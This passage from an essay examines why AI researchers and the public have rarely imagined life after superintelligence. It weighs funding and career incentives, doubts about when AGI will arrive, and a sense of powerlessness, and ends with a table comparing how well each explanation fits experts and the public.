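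Powell concludes that the researchers' claim that it was "too early to speculate" was disingenuous, since they speculated freely about everything except whether to limit their own research. She thinks threats to funding were one motive. Another was confidence in the technology. John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, thought policy could wait because he expected AI to show people the consequences of different policies much more clearly. This is an early form of the deferral argument. He considered AI's effect on human motivation the largest unknown, and wondered whether there would always be more to discover, but he didn't think it was time to work on these questions.

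The title and the list changed while the threat to Michie's funding was growing, which suggests but doesn't prove that the threat prompted the changes. He might have added benefits anyway, because a discussion of social implications would be incomplete without them. He also kept pursuing the subject despite the threat. He tried to arrange follow-up meetings for 1974, 1975 and 1976, invited a historian and a Labour politician, and proposed an undergraduate course. These efforts failed largely because he couldn't get money or enough participants. Of his guests, the banker was the one who kept writing to him about the subject.

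Researchers' training may explain the neglect as much as money does. The director of the villa thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Nielsen argues that experts acquire their intuitions over thousands of hours, so a physicist may have good intuitions about what nature permits and poor ones about economics, and an economist the reverse. A machine learning researcher who says nothing about families after AGI may just be keeping to what she knows.

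Later evidence suggests the same. By the late 1980s, according to Bostrom, academics and their funders disliked the label "AI", so speculation about superintelligence must have been even less welcome. In 2025, Duvenaud suspected that experts were similarly reluctant to speculate. Yet experts seem able to think about the aftermath when asked, as in the Elon canvass, or when paid to, as Google DeepMind's economists are.

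### Doubt about dates

People who doubt that AGI is near have a good excuse for not planning around it. If this explains the neglect, those who expect AGI soonest should have thought hardest about life afterwards. The explanation fits the first decade of this century well. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 percent of voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. The AAAI panel met less than three years later, so its lack of interest in the aftermath is easy to understand.

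The pioneers' neglect of the question is hard to explain by a belief that superintelligence was far off. Bostrom writes that in the 1940s people often expected machines with general human intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date then receded by a year every year. If expecting such machines soon made people think about the consequences, researchers in the 1950s and 1960s should have written many books on the subject. A majority in Michie's poll also expected human-level machines within fifty years, yet he couldn't find enough colleagues for a second meeting.

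Twenty years may be a particularly convenient timeline for forecasters to predict for AGI. Bostrom notes that it is near enough to attract attention and may be about as long as a forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to his reputation if he is wrong. It could also make forecasters less curious about what follows, since a researcher of 45 who expects AGI when she is 65 won't have to wonder what it will do to her own job.

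Even people who accept that AGI is coming may not think through its effects. Some animal welfare advocates expect it to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat, which is grown from cells without raising animals. They also expect the farm lobby to keep pressing for bans, so they conclude that their movement will still need skilled campaigners and good relations with policymakers. They assume that politics will still work as it does in 2026. But an AGI that could design cheaper meat could also campaign better than the movement's staff, and the farm lobby would have one too. Legislatures might depend on AI for their decisions, or might have lost the power to make them.

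The advocates could still be right about the first few years. Laws often outlast the conditions that produced them, and a government that succeeds in limiting AI will probably do it by law. But the advocates would need to argue for this. If they are wrong, their plan for the years after AGI applies only to a world without AGI.

### Powerlessness

Many people, including the truck driver Ron Theusch and the AI company employee whom Teslo met, seem to believe that they can't affect what happens. Wang accused his whole industry of treating superintelligence as inevitable. Powell finds the same assumption at Lake Como in 1972, where technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want, limited what the researchers were prepared to discuss.

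Most people individually have almost no power over AI policy. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote rarely decides an election. Suppose a wise policy on AI would be worth $100,000 to Nora, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of bringing it about. Her expected gain from voting well is one cent, which is less than a minute of her time is worth. She may study the subject out of interest or duty, but she has no selfish reason to. This would help explain why voters can fear extinction and still not count AI among their most important issues.

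People can prepare for events they can't prevent. Nora can't influence whether superintelligence arrives, but she can decide whether to pay off the mortgage early or put the money into a university fund. People who believe the outcome is fixed should therefore stop planning for their country sooner than they stop planning for themselves. If they don't plan for themselves either, they must also believe that nothing they could do would help, or not know what to do.

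Powerlessness doesn't explain very well why people lack a picture of life after superintelligence. The man Teslo met had at least an idea of who would rule, and his fatalism seems to have grown out of it. People also often think a great deal about things they can't change, including their own deaths.

### Experts and the public

Several of these causes can operate at once, and they fit the two groups differently.

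| Explanation | Experts | The public |
|---|---|---|
| The aftermath is unpredictable | Plausible, but they are vague about human-level AI too | Little evidence |
| Distant events seem abstract | Poor fit for those who expect AGI soon | Good fit, though the measured effect is small |
| Good futures are hard to describe | Plausible for meaning and pleasure, not for money | Plausible for the same subjects |
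| Careers discourage speculation | Best fit, with documents from 1972 | Doesn't apply |
| AGI seems far off | Good fit around 2006, poor fit for the pioneers and for AI companies today | Partial fit, since many doubt that AI will surpass people |
| Nobody can change the outcome | Explains why some have no plan | Explains missing plans better than missing pictures |

Among experts, professional rewards deserve the most weight as an explanation. AI researchers have repeatedly raised the question, discussed it intelligently for a few days or a few pages, and then gone back to their usual work. Professional rewards can account for this pattern, but the other explanations can't, because researchers who found the future unimaginable would not have got that far, and those who thought AGI was centuries away would have had no reason to start.

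The best guess about why the public has neglected the question is that superintelligence seems remote and people couldn't alter it anyway, so they have little reason to work out how it would affect their communities. This guess rests on a few interviews, polls that asked about other things, and experiments on everyday subjects such as camping trips and locked doors. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of people why they haven't thought about life after superintelligence.
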